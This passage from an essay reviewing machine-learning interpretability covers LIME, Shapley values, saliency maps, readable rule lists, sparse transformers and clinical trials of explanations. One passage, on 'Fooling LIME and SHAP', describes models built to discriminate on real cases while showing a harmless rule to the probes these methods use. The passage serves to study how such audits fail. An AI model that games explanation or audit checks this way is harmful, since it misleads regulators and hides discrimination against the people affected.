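Fleisher argues that LIME's formulas are useful for the same reasons. They are simple enough to grasp, and by giving minor features a weight of zero, they show which ones can be ignored. They also single out the causal pattern that a user cares about. The trader could use such a formula to tell growers that the network accepts fruit whose colour and softness add up to more than 11. The formula leaves out the redness neuron, so it is false as a general description. But it matches the network on all fruit up to colour 8, and most growers could use it to decide when to pick.

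The formula may leave out the cases in which the network fails. Suppose growers introduce a variety that is deep red and already ripe at softness 5. The network wrongly rejects this fruit, but the formula implies that the network will accept it, so a trader who relied on the formula would have no warning of the mistakes.

Fleisher concedes that LIME ignores large changes to a feature, but argues that this suits users' needs. Someone refused a loan can do more with advice about a small rise in income than about an enormous change in past borrowing. This is a good reason to give the applicant a LIME explanation, but a poor reason for a bank to rely on one when deciding whether to use the model in another country, where applicants may differ greatly from those in its training data.

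Catherine Elgin, a philosopher whom both Páez and Fleisher draw on, counts a model as "true enough" when it is false only of cases that nobody cares about. Physicists can use the gas law safely because they know the conditions in which it breaks down. In *Explaining Explanations in AI*, Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2018) say that people who use simplified accounts of AI models need the same kind of knowledge, and warn that an approximation can mislead those who do not understand its limits. Fleisher has a good answer to the claim that a false account can never give understanding. But the comparison with the gas law supports a particular explanation only once someone knows where that explanation fails, and finding this out is often the hardest part for large networks.

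### Real mechanisms or good predictions?

Realists about explanation hold that a good account of a model has to describe what happens inside it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend this view and distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps match the model's intermediate values too. A description of the trader's original network would be behaviourally faithful to its twin, but not explanatorily faithful. For a fruit of colour 6 and softness 7, it would include a redness neuron with the value 0, whereas the twin has a greenness neuron with the value 6.

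The difference matters in practice when somebody changes the network. If the trader disables the redness neuron in the original, it accepts any fruit whose scores add up to more than 11. If she disables the greenness neuron in the twin, it accepts completely green, rock-hard fruit. She could not have predicted these results from an account that covered only inputs and outputs.

An explanation can also fit a model's outputs well but be wrong about what causes them. An article in JPT, a magazine for petroleum engineers, gives the example of COMPAS, a proprietary tool for predicting reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica approximated its scores with a linear formula that included race, and people used the formula to accuse COMPAS of depending on race. The article points out that this does not follow, because COMPAS may instead use other variables correlated with race.

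Instrumentalists reply that an explanation is a tool that need only predict well. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen holds a related view of science, called constructive empiricism. He argues that a theory should be empirically adequate, meaning that it fits everything people can observe. In his view, scientists can accept a theory without believing its claims about things nobody can observe, and can choose between equally adequate theories based on convenience.

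Müller, Toborek and colleagues, in *Constructive Empiricism for Explainable AI*, turn this into requirements for a "theory" of a black box. It has to agree with all the outputs observed so far, predict new ones well enough for the user's purposes, and be open to revision when an output contradicts it. Their algorithm builds such a theory from labelled boxes. For the fruit network, one box might cover colour 4 to 8 and softness 8 to 10, with the label "ripe". If the network then classifies a fruit in that box as unripe, the algorithm breaks the box into its individual observations and merges them again into boxes that fit the new output.

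Müller and colleagues note that a decision tree could reproduce a model's predictions for entirely different reasons, so they build each box only from features that a separate explanation method marks as important. This brings back a claim about the model's inner workings, which is only as reliable as that method.

Van Fraassen's distinction also applies differently to networks than to atoms. Anyone with the weights can read the exact value of every neuron, so an empiricist who has them should want a theory that gets these values right too. Getting them right would be enough to tell the trader's network from its twin. What the values represent remains in dispute. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare the "features" that researchers look for in networks to subatomic particles, which physicists also had to infer. They hold that a network that generalises contains a single correct explanation of its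 own behaviour. They add that their field depends on a conjecture that people can understand this explanation, which Lillicrap and Kording doubt.

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, take a middle position. They value accounts of mechanisms because these show how to change a system's behaviour, but they see no reason to expect one correct way of dividing a network into parts. Biologists study cells, organs and ecosystems without treating any one of these as the true level. Williams and colleagues would judge a division by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. This view keeps the most persuasive part of realism, since disabling the redness and greenness neurons does have different effects, without requiring neurons to be the right parts to study in a larger network.

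### Do people need to understand the model at all?

The philosopher Maya Krishnan doubts that interpretability should be a goal in itself. Pedeferri (2021), summarising her paper in *Against Interpretability*, says she argues that the term is too unclear to serve as a requirement, and that people usually want interpretability for the sake of something else, such as fairness or a justified decision. They may be able to get that in other ways. If the trader worries that her network treats one grower unfairly, she can check without understanding the network, by cutting open samples of rejected fruit from every grower and comparing how many were ripe.

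Understanding a model may not give people what they want. Krishnan points out that the causes of an output are not the same as a justification for it. Someone who asks a colleague to defend an answer does not want to know which of the colleague's neurons fired. The redness neuron explains why the network rejected a deep red fruit, but the rejection was justified only if such fruit is unripe.

The goals sometimes conflict. *Trade-offs Between Fairness and Interpretability in Machine Learning* reports that for a simplified classifier there is always a more complex one that is both fairer and more accurate. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* makes an argument like Krishnan's about AI safety. It argues that interpretability research in that field pursues too many aims at once and would do better to pursue each directly. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, however,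 warns that if researchers judge interpretability methods only by measured results on safety tasks, the methods that survive will be those that score well, whether or not they help anyone understand models better.

Fleisher answers the charge that interpretability is unclear by defining an interpretable model as one that the people concerned can understand to a sufficient degree. This definition is only as clear as the word "understand", but the fruit network suggests that people can make the word precise by saying what they want to be able to do. Krishnan does not claim to have made a "decisive case" for giving up the concept.

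Her argument is strongest when people can directly measure what they care about. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote also judges opacity in medical models by its effect on particular purposes. But one of these is making sure that a model will work on new patients, which nobody can measure before the patients arrive. Similarly, the trader can't cut open the new deep red variety until it reaches the market. She could still discover the penalty for redness by reading the weights or by feeding the network invented scores. With two inputs she would soon find it, but with a photograph she would need some idea of what to try.

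## Could a readable model predict as well?

The trader can find her network's penalty for deep red fruit because the network is small enough to read. On some kinds of data, readable models predict as well as large opaque ones, or nearly as well, though many people assume they do worse. On other kinds, nobody has found a readable model that comes close.

### Two cultures of statistics

In *Statistical Modeling*, Leo Breiman (2001) divided statisticians into two cultures. The larger, which he put at 98 per cent, assumes a form for the process that produced the data, such as a weighted sum of the inputs plus random noise. Its members estimate the weights and read them as facts about the world. Members of the smaller culture treat the process as unknown and look for any function that predicts well on held-out cases. Breiman sided with the smaller culture and complained that members of the larger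 one often drew conclusions from an assumed process without checking that it fitted the data.

Breiman also pointed out that very different models can predict equally well. There are about 140,000 ways to choose five variables from 30, and many of the resulting formulas usually have errors within 1 per cent of the lowest. He gave three examples that relied on almost entirely different variables. When he trained a small neural network 100 times from different starting weights, he found 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film in which four witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same events.

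Breiman nevertheless thought that accuracy generally requires complexity. He gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. He gave random forests, which combine the votes of many trees, an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction. In his comparison, the forest made fewer errors than a single tree on all ten datasets.

### Why many good models may include a simple one

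The Rashomon set, which formalises Breiman's observation, contains every model in a class whose training error is at most *ε* above that of the best model in the class. If the trader's best network has a training error of 5 per cent and *ε* is 1 percentage point, the set contains every network of that type with a training error of 6 per cent or less.

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019) argue in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* that a large Rashomon set is likely to contain a simple model. They consider a complex class of models that contains a simpler class, as the class of formulas with any coefficients contains those with only a few whole-number coefficients. Suppose every good complex model has a simple one within a distance *δ*, so that the two give similar outputs. If similar outputs always mean similar errors, the simple model is nearly as good. The Rashomon set then contains at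 least as many simple models as the number of separate balls of radius *δ* that fit inside it.

Suppose 500 simple models are scattered at random through a huge class. The chance that at least one of them is good depends on how much of the class is good. If 1 per cent of the class is good, the chance that none of the 500 is good is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7 per cent. If only one model in 100,000 is good, that chance is 99.5 per cent. Semenova and colleagues also analyse a random scatter of this kind, but call it artificial. Real simple models may all lie in one part of the class, far from the good ones.

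The argument also needs a measure of error that changes gradually. A count of mistakes can jump, because a tiny change in a network's total can turn "ripe" into "unripe". Semenova and colleagues concede that most of their conditions are hard to verify in practice. As a rough check, they suggest running several very different algorithms on the same data. If all do about equally well, the Rashomon set is probably large, and a search for a readable model is worth the effort.

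Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, adds that noise makes these sets larger. When cases with the same inputs can turn out differently, complex models overfit, so analysts move to simpler classes, in which a larger share of the models do about equally well. Breiman's results partly fit this account. On a diabetes dataset, the forest's error was 24.2 per cent and the tree's was 25.3 per cent. On letter recognition, a task with little noise, the errors were 3.4 and 12.4 per cent. A dataset on types of glass fits less well, with errors of 22.0 and 30.4 per cent. Rudin also objects that Breiman's trees came from a 1984 method that picks one question at a time, so a better tree of the same size may have existed.

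### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that, for decisions such as bail or medical treatment, people should build a readable model instead of explaining an opaque one afterwards. An explanation that always matched the opaque model could replace it. If an explanation matches the model only 90 per cent of the time, it is wrong in the other 10 per cent, and a user cannot tell which cases those are.

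Opaque models also make ordinary mistakes harder to catch. COMPAS, a proprietary score for predicting reoffending, uses more than 130 factors. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of the entries, about 73 per cent of defendants will have at least one error in their data. COMPAS also leaves out the seriousness of the current crime. Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this, though they would see it at once in a readable model.

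Her main example is a list of rules that an algorithm called CORELS learned from records in Broward County, Florida:

1. If the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

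CORELS looks for the list with the lowest value of

training error + *λ* × number of rules.

With *λ* at 0.005, an extra rule must lower the error by at least half a percentage point to be included. On these data, the algorithm took less than a minute to prove that no other list scores better. In *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017), lists learned this way were correct for 66.5 per cent of held-out defendants on average over ten tests, and COMPAS was correct for 66.0 per cent. The results varied by about 2 points from test to test, so the half-point difference doesn't show that either is more accurate.

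COMPAS is a weak test case, however, because experts designed it by hand and it seems to be secret rather than too complex to follow. The tie therefore shows that secrecy did not make its predictions more accurate, but it is little evidence about large learned models. Rudin has better evidence from a 2018 contest run by the credit-scoring company FICO. The organisers asked entrants to build a black box and then explain it, but one team submitted a readable additive model that predicted just as well.

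An additive model gives each input its own curve and adds up the results, so people can inspect each curve separately. For whole-number scores, one such model always gives the same prediction as the trader's nine-number network. To use it, the trader adds softness to colour, counting colour 9 as 6 and colour 10 as 4, and accepts the fruit if the sum is above 11. A linear formula could not match the network, because it cannot raise the sum as colour increases to 8 and then lower it. Rudin thinks Breiman saw a conflict between simplicity and accuracy partly because the simple models he had in mind were mostly linear.

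### Opaque models for tables

In 2025 Noah Hollmann and colleagues published a strong new competitor, TabPFN, in *Nature*. It is a network trained on a huge number of artificial tables. Given a table of labelled and unlabelled cases, it predicts the missing labels without further training. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 types of model on 51 datasets and found that networks of this kind did best on the smaller datasets.

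Erickson and colleagues rank models by Elo, the rating system used in chess. A model with a 400-point lead over another is expected to win ten times for every loss. *TabAbax* (2026) reports ratings for a larger collection of datasets, BeyondArena. The table separates its 98 classification datasets from the 44 on which models predict a number. All the models except TabPFN are tuned combinations of several versions.

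| Model | Predicting a category | Predicting a number |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3.5 | 1,377 | 1,383 |
| LightGBM (adds up many trees) | 1,143 | 1,170 |
| Random forest | 962 | 924 |
| Linear model | 949 | 793 |

Linear models are clearly behind TabPFN, although they nearly match random forests at predicting categories. But Elo measures how often a model wins, not by how much. On 49 classification datasets in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), TabPFN's average score was 0.854, against 0.828 for XGBoost, another method that adds up trees. *TabTune* (2025) puts the typical gain over such methods at 2 to 4 percentage points of accuracy. Rudin's 2025 statement that complex networks "haven't made a dent" on many noisy problems now looks too strong.

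XGBoost is not readable either, so a readable model might trail TabPFN by more than XGBoost does. The evidence suggests readable models often trail XGBoost only slightly. *XNNTab* (2025) describes a neural network designed to be readable, which matched XGBoost on two datasets and fell slightly below it on three others. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) reports that opaque combinations of models were more accurate than readable ones across 16 biopharmaceutical tasks, but by a limited margin.

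Finding the right readable model can take work. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested 16 readable methods on 216 datasets. A kind of additive model and a method that searches for short formulas were usually the best at predicting numbers. No method was consistently best for predicting categories, and a dataset's properties gave little help in choosing one. Methods that enforce simplicity also took much longer to train.

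Readable models may still have an advantage on noisy data. *TabAbax* introduces a network similar to TabPFN. The new network's makers removed artificial tables with very weak patterns from its training data, and they warn that it may therefore do worse on real data with weak signals and a lot of noise. Rudin expects simple models to do well on such data.

Some researchers use an opaque network to produce a readable model. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes GAMformer, a network that takes in a table and returns the curves of an additive model. It may be impossible to follow how GAMformer arrived at the curves, but anyone can read them and test them on new cases.

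Rudin proposed that regulators ban opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions whenever a readable model performs equally well. Such a ban would not cover a hospital whose opaque model is 2 points more accurate than any readable one. She also made a weaker proposal, that anyone introducing an opaque model must report the accuracy of readable ones too. This suits the recent evidence better, because the hospital could then decide whether 2 points are worth the loss of readability.

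### Images, proteins and language

Additive models and rule lists work on tables because a column such as age means something by itself. A rule about the brightness of one point in a photograph would be useless, because that brightness has no meaning on its own. No short list of rules comes near the accuracy of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's network for predicting a protein's shape from its chemical sequence.

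For images, Rudin proposes a network that compares parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures. It might classify a bird as a clay-coloured sparrow because its head and throat resemble those of known clay-coloured sparrows. The network actually uses these comparisons to calculate its answer, and such networks have been about as accurate as the ones they were built from. But a person can follow only the last step, because the network also learns what counts as a resemblance. Someone who sees two similar heads does not know which similarity the network measured.

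In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make whole language models easier to read. They trained small models on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero, leaving about one in 1,000 nonzero in the sparsest models. For each of 20 simple tasks, they then searched for the smallest circuit, or set of connected components, that could do it. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

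In one task, the model has to close a quotation with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another distinguishes double from single. A later component copies this information to the end of the text, where the model predicts the closing mark. The full circuit has 12 components and 9 connections. The model still did the task almost perfectly when the researchers disabled everything else, and did badly when they disabled only the circuit.

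Gao and colleagues found a reason to distrust the model in a second circuit. This circuit detects whether a list contains another list by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. They reasoned that a long list would dilute this average and cause the model to close nested lists incorrectly, which it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake, which a test with only short lists would not have revealed.

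Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Each of the three circuits they studied closely took about a day of a researcher's work. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that many of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained one at a time, unlike the weights in ordinary models, but this does not reduce the computing that sparse models need. Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable language models.

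### Readable and wrong

A readable model that predicts well may still rely on a misleading correlation, like the colour rule that fails in the orchard where ripe fruit stays green. Choosing the simplest model does not resolve underspecification, because a colour rule and a softness rule can be equally simple and both belong to the Rashomon set. A large Rashomon set makes a readable model easier to find, but other readable models may then fit the data just as well and suggest different causes.

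The Florida rules have a similar limitation. Rudin notes that past crimes help to predict future ones but do not cause them. The rules also predict arrests, which depend on the police as well as on the defendant. They do not include race, yet among people who were not arrested again, both CORELS and COMPAS wrongly predicted an arrest much more often for black defendants than for white ones. Readers need the records as well as the rules to discover this disparity.

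Readability helps most when the reader knows something that is missing from the data. When Rudin worked on predicting fires and explosions in New York's manholes, complex methods did no better than a simple formula. The power engineers could understand the formula, so their comments helped her team find faults in the data and improve the predictions. Similarly, a grower who knows the green variety would reject the colour rule on reading it, but a trader who had never heard of that variety would probably find the rule sensible and use it.

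## What do explanations of single predictions show?

A hospital or bank whose best model is opaque can still use post-hoc methods to explain that model's predictions one at a time. Most of these methods use feature attribution, which gives each input a score for its part in the prediction. If a grower asks why the trader's network rejected his fruit of colour 9 and softness 4, the trader could show him one score for colour and one for softness. She might also use the scores to check that the network relies on sensible features. Both uses assume that the scores show how the network would respond to a different fruit, but several popular methods do not guarantee this.

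### How the methods work

LIME builds its linear formula from altered copies of the case it explains. Ribeiro and colleagues used this method to explain why their newsgroup classifier assigned a post to the atheism class.

1. They delete words from the post at random, and repeat this to make thousands of altered copies.
2. They run the classifier on each copy and record the probability it gives for "atheism".
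3. They give each copy a weight of exp(−*D*²/σ²), where *D* is its distance from the original post and σ is a width they choose. Copies that lost only a few words count most.
4. They pick a handful of words and fit a formula that adds up one coefficient for each of those words present, keeping the weighted squared error as small as possible.

The coefficients are the explanation. If "Posting" has a coefficient of 0.2, copies with the word tend to get a probability about 20 points higher than similar copies without it. For photographs, the method greys out patches instead of deleting words. It needs no access to the weights, but it can explain a prediction only in terms of the features it alters. For example, Ribeiro and colleagues note that the presence or absence of patches cannot explain why a model classifies sepia-toned photographs as "retro". They also warn that there may be no linear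 formula that fits if the model is highly nonlinear even near the case, and suggest reporting how well the formula matched the model's predictions for the altered copies.

Gradient saliency maps do use the weights. The gradient gives, for each input, the rate at which the output changes when that input changes very slightly. For a fruit of colour 9 and softness 6, the total in the trader's network falls by 2 per point of colour and rises by 1 per point of softness, so the gradient is (−2, 1). The same calculation on a photograph gives a number for every pixel, and a picture of those numbers is a saliency map, or heatmap.

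A gradient can miss the effects of larger changes to the input. At colour 3 and softness 4, both middle neurons output zero and the gradient is (0, 0), although the network would accept a much softer fruit of that colour. A variant called integrated gradients deals with this by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a baseline, such as an all-black image, to the input. It then multiplies each average by the difference between the input and the baseline.

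Shapley values come from a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for sharing the proceeds of a joint venture. Start from a baseline case and switch the features to their actual values one at a time. Credit each feature with the change in output when its turn comes, then average over every possible order. For *n* features, the value of feature *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)].

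The sum runs over every set *S* of features that leaves out *i*. The output *v*(*S*) is what the model returns when the features in *S* have their actual values and the others have baseline values. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*. The Shapley values always add up to the difference between the output for the case and the output for the baseline. SHAP, a widely used tool that Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, usually estimates these values, because even 20 features form more than a million sets.

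A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the case that would have changed the prediction, instead of giving scores. The network would have accepted the grower's fruit at colour 8 instead of 9, or at softness 6 instead of 4, and anyone can confirm this by running the network again. But each statement covers only the change it mentions. At colour 7 the network would have rejected the fruit again, so a grower who concluded that less red is better would be wrong. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a randomised comparison in which counterfactual pictures did better than LIME on understanding, trust and satisfaction. However, the 118 participants were not medical experts, and higher trust is an improvement only if the model is trustworthy.

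### The same scores for different rules

Suppose the trader records only whether a fruit is red (1) or green (0), and soft (1) or hard (0). A strict rule accepts fruit that is red *and* soft, and a lenient rule accepts fruit that is red *or* soft. Both rules reject the baseline, a green, hard fruit (0, 0), and accept the grower's fruit, which is red and soft (1, 1).

The output rises from 0 to 1 only when the second feature switches under the strict rule, and as soon as the first one switches under the lenient rule. Each feature goes first in one of the two orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2 under both rules. Yet if the fruit had been green and soft, the strict rule would have rejected it and the lenient rule would have accepted it.

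| For the red, soft fruit | Strict rule | Lenient rule |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value of each feature | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| LIME coefficient of each feature, all four fruits weighted equally | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| LIME coefficient of each feature, σ = 1 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| Output after changing one feature to its baseline value | 0 | 1 |

The Shapley values correctly divide up the difference from the baseline, but they don't show the grower what would have happened to a green fruit. LIME's coefficients depend on the width, σ. With σ set to 1 and *D* counting the changed features, the green, hard fruit has almost no weight, so the coefficients are close to the effect of changing a single feature. A user who leaves the width at its default may not know what the coefficients measure.

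In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022, published in *PNAS* in 2024), Blair Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the difficulty affects every method that is both complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the case and its baseline output. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate functions of its features, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function.

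The trader's readable version of her network shows why these two properties cause trouble. It adds softness to colour, but counts colour 9 as 6 and colour 10 as 4. Suppose another model adds softness to two-thirds of the colour value. Both models count colour 9 as 6 and the baseline, colour 0, as 0, so any complete and linear method has to give colour a score of 6 in both. But raising colour from 9 to 10 lowers the first model's sum by 2 and raises the second's by two-thirds.

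The theorem assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine a given behaviour near the case with many different behaviours further away, and that the baseline includes cases outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. Neural networks easily meet the first condition. When both hold, using the scores alone to judge whether a model behaves in a certain way near the case is, in the worst case, no better than random guessing. The scores alone therefore cannot guarantee a correct answer about whether a slightly higher income would have got an applicant the loan, or whether a diagnosis would change without the hospital's marker on the X-ray.

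Other questions can still be answered. If the trader already knows that a model is linear, she can divide the colour score of 6 by the 9 points of colour to recover the weight of two-thirds. Gradients correctly describe the effect of very small changes. Anyone who can run the model can also change the feature and look at the new output. Bilodeau and colleagues show that repeating this for a clearly defined question can work better than many elaborate methods. Their theorem shows what can go wrong, but not how often it does in the models people use.

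### Testing the explanations

A simple edge detector can produce a picture similar to a convincing heatmap of a bird in a photograph, without using the model that the heatmap is meant to explain. To test whether heatmaps depend on what a network has learned, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced the weights of trained image networks with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back, and checked whether the maps changed. Plain gradient maps did, but maps from Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values on the way back through the network, hardly changed.

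With integrated gradients, the bird remained visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers, because the method multiplies the gradient by the image. But the pattern of positive and negative scores lost its correlation with the original almost at once, a change that a reader judging by eye would have missed.

In a second test, the researchers trained networks on randomly shuffled labels until the networks fitted more than 95 per cent of the labels. The labels had no relation to the handwritten digits, yet Guided Backpropagation still marked most of the digit as relevant. Developers still use such checks. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that the maps of a new image classifier changed greatly when its developers randomised the weights. Passing such a check shows that a map depends on the model, but not that the map is right.

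A harder test is whether explanations reveal a shortcut that nobody suspects. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) built models with known faults by adding a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to all the training images in one class, such as hand X-rays of children before puberty. They counted a model as faulty if adding the signal to other images moved more than 85 per cent of them into that class, and as normal if it moved fewer than 10 per cent.

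When an image contained the tag, four gradient-based methods highlighted it in the faulty models. On the hand X-rays, the maps' similarity to an ideal map that marked only the tag was 0.65 to 0.81, where 1 means identical. But an engineer who does not suspect the tag may look only at images without it, where no map can highlight it. The methods did badly on the blurred background even when the researchers knew about it. They also gave false alarms when the researchers put the tag on images given to a normal model. That model ignored the tag, but the maps' similarity to the faulty model's ideal map was still 0.46 to 0.61.

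The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, how strongly they would recommend dog-breed classifiers, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). People who had no warning about shortcuts and saw only predictions gave faulty models a median of 4. Explanations lowered this to 3, which is more cautious but not a rejection. Among people who had been warned, only those who used TCAV rejected the faulty models, with a median of 2. TCAV measures how much a model depends on a concept that the user names in advance, so it suits someone who already has a suspicion.

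*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some post-hoc methods may be able to detect unknown shortcuts. It compares explanations of models that have a shortcut with explanations of models that don't. An engineer who has only a single suspect model can't make this comparison.

Someone can also design a model to deceive these methods. LIME and SHAP both run the model on altered cases, which often look unlike any real one. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Dylan Slack and colleagues exploited this by building models that discriminated on real cases and switched to a harmless rule on cases that looked artificial. The explanations then tended to feature the harmless rule. A regulator who relied on either method could therefore clear a lender whose model discriminates against every real applicant from some group.

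### Do explanations help people trust the right predictions?

An accurate explanation is no use to a reader who cannot act on it. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues studied this in a randomised experiment with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, published in *JAMA* in 2023. The clinicians used symptoms, test results and chest X-rays to diagnose patients who had acute respiratory failure. Without a model, they were right 73.0 per cent of the time. Each then saw three cases with predictions from a sound model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. About half also saw heatmaps.

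Clinicians' accuracy rose by 2.9 percentage points with the sound model without heatmaps and by 4.4 with them. With the biased model, it fell by 11.3 points without heatmaps and by 9.1 with them. The researchers estimated that heatmaps improved accuracy in the biased cases by 2.3 points (95 per cent confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The experiment therefore did not show that heatmaps protect clinicians from bad advice, though a moderate benefit remains possible.

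According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, one biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps exposed this fault by highlighting signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density. Some clinicians accepted the diagnosis anyway, so more faithful heatmaps would not have helped them.

Later studies have mostly found that predictions help but explanations add little. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, predictions raised clinicians' accuracy from 66.2 to 72.3 per cent. Explanations brought no significant further gain in accuracy, though they did increase trust and confidence. The review of medical imaging methods describes 35 neurosurgeons whose accuracy on brain scans rose from 82.5 to 87.7 per cent with predictions. Adding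 heatmaps raised it to 88.5 per cent, which was not a significant further gain.

Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, measured clinicians' reliance on a model as well as their accuracy. Ten clinicians estimated the age of fetuses from ultrasound images. Their average error was 23.5 days alone, 15.7 with the model's estimates, and 14.3 when they also saw explanations in the form of similar images from the training data. Reliance was appropriate if a clinician used the model's estimate when it was better than their own and ignored it when it was worse. This happened in 65.8 per cent of cases without explanations and 69.2 per cent with them, a difference that could easily be chance with ten people. Clinicians also responded very differently to the explanations. One clinician's agreement with the model rose from 49 to 98 per cent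 after seeing them, and another's fell from 97 to 69.

A 2026 meta-analysis, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, also reports a small average gain from adding explanations to predictions. Studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger gains. Some studies also leave out cases in which the advice is wrong, which matter most for trust. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only cases in which the advice was correct, so a participant who followed it blindly would have done well.

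Language models can explain their advice in prose, which might be easier to use than a heatmap. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each, with or without advice from GPT-4, a model from 2023. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those with no advice and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

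Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists catch the model's errors, but their figures on wrong advice do not support this. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the advice in 30.4 per cent of cases with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6 per cent with the plain diagnosis. When the model listed five possible diagnoses with short justifications, they followed its wrong first choice in 80 per cent of such cases. The step-by-step advice was also right more often than the plain advice, in 80 per cent of cases compared with 75 per cent. When the researchers kept only cases in which all the formats were right or all were wrong, step-by-step reasoning had no significant effect.

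The effect of an explanation also varies with the reader and the task. Cau and Spano (2025) found that when a model made wrong predictions with low confidence, explanations reduced over-reliance among people who do not much enjoy effortful thinking and increased it among people who do. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports that written explanations gave the best results on verbal logic questions, but no form of support was best for every task. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) links greater over-reliance partly to people's increased trust and feeling of understanding. Participants who scored better on a test of which features mattered also made better decisions with the model, so what people learn from an explanation may matter more than how much they like it.

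*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) argues that critics ask too much of these explanations, because human experts often give reasons that do not match how they reached a judgement, and people rely on those reasons anyway. The paper cites an experiment by Julian Senoner and colleagues in which heatmaps made radiologists 4.7 points more accurate at finding lung lesions than predictions alone did. The radiologists became more likely to follow correct predictions and to overrule wrong ones. Jabbour and colleagues had looked for this effect and did not find it.

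The two tasks may explain the difference. A radiologist who sees a highlighted spot can judge whether it is a lesion. A clinician who sees highlighted bones has to work out that the model is using age, and then decide what that means for the prediction. If so, explanations help most when they direct an expert to evidence that the expert can assess without the model. This benefit comes from checking the patient, so it gives little reason to trust the model on the next patient.

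### What agreement between methods proves

Hatherley and colleagues recommend combining explanations from several methods, since any single method can mislead. Schuster and Boge propose formal criteria. Each method should first pass on its own, by giving similar explanations for similar models or cases and different explanations for clearly different ones. Then different methods with the same purpose should agree about the same prediction. The idea comes from experimental science, where a result is more credible if instruments with different weaknesses all produce it. Schuster and Boge treat the criteria as necessary for trust but not as proof, because every method might agree and still be wrong.

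Popular methods often fail the criteria. Schuster and Boge cite studies in which LIME and SHAP rarely agreed, and they interpret the 2018 randomisation results as a failure to distinguish different models. The criteria are therefore useful for rejecting explanations. How much they support an explanation depends on how independent the methods are, and LIME and SHAP both work by running the model on altered cases. A model built to behave harmlessly on such cases can lead both methods to a false explanation, and their agreement would then make that explanation look better supported.

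Explanation methods can agree and still mislead, even when the model was not built to deceive. For the red, soft fruit, Shapley values, equally weighted LIME and integrated gradients all give each feature 1/2 under both the strict and the lenient rule. For integrated gradients, this assumes that the trader writes the strict rule as the product of the two inputs and the lenient rule as their sum minus their product. The requirement that different models get different explanations would expose the problem, but only if the trader thought to compare her rule with the other one. The same thing happened with real images in the hospital-tag experiment, where all four methods gave considerable weight to a tag that the normal model ignored. All four were based on gradients, so Schuster and Boge could fairly reply that they were not independent.

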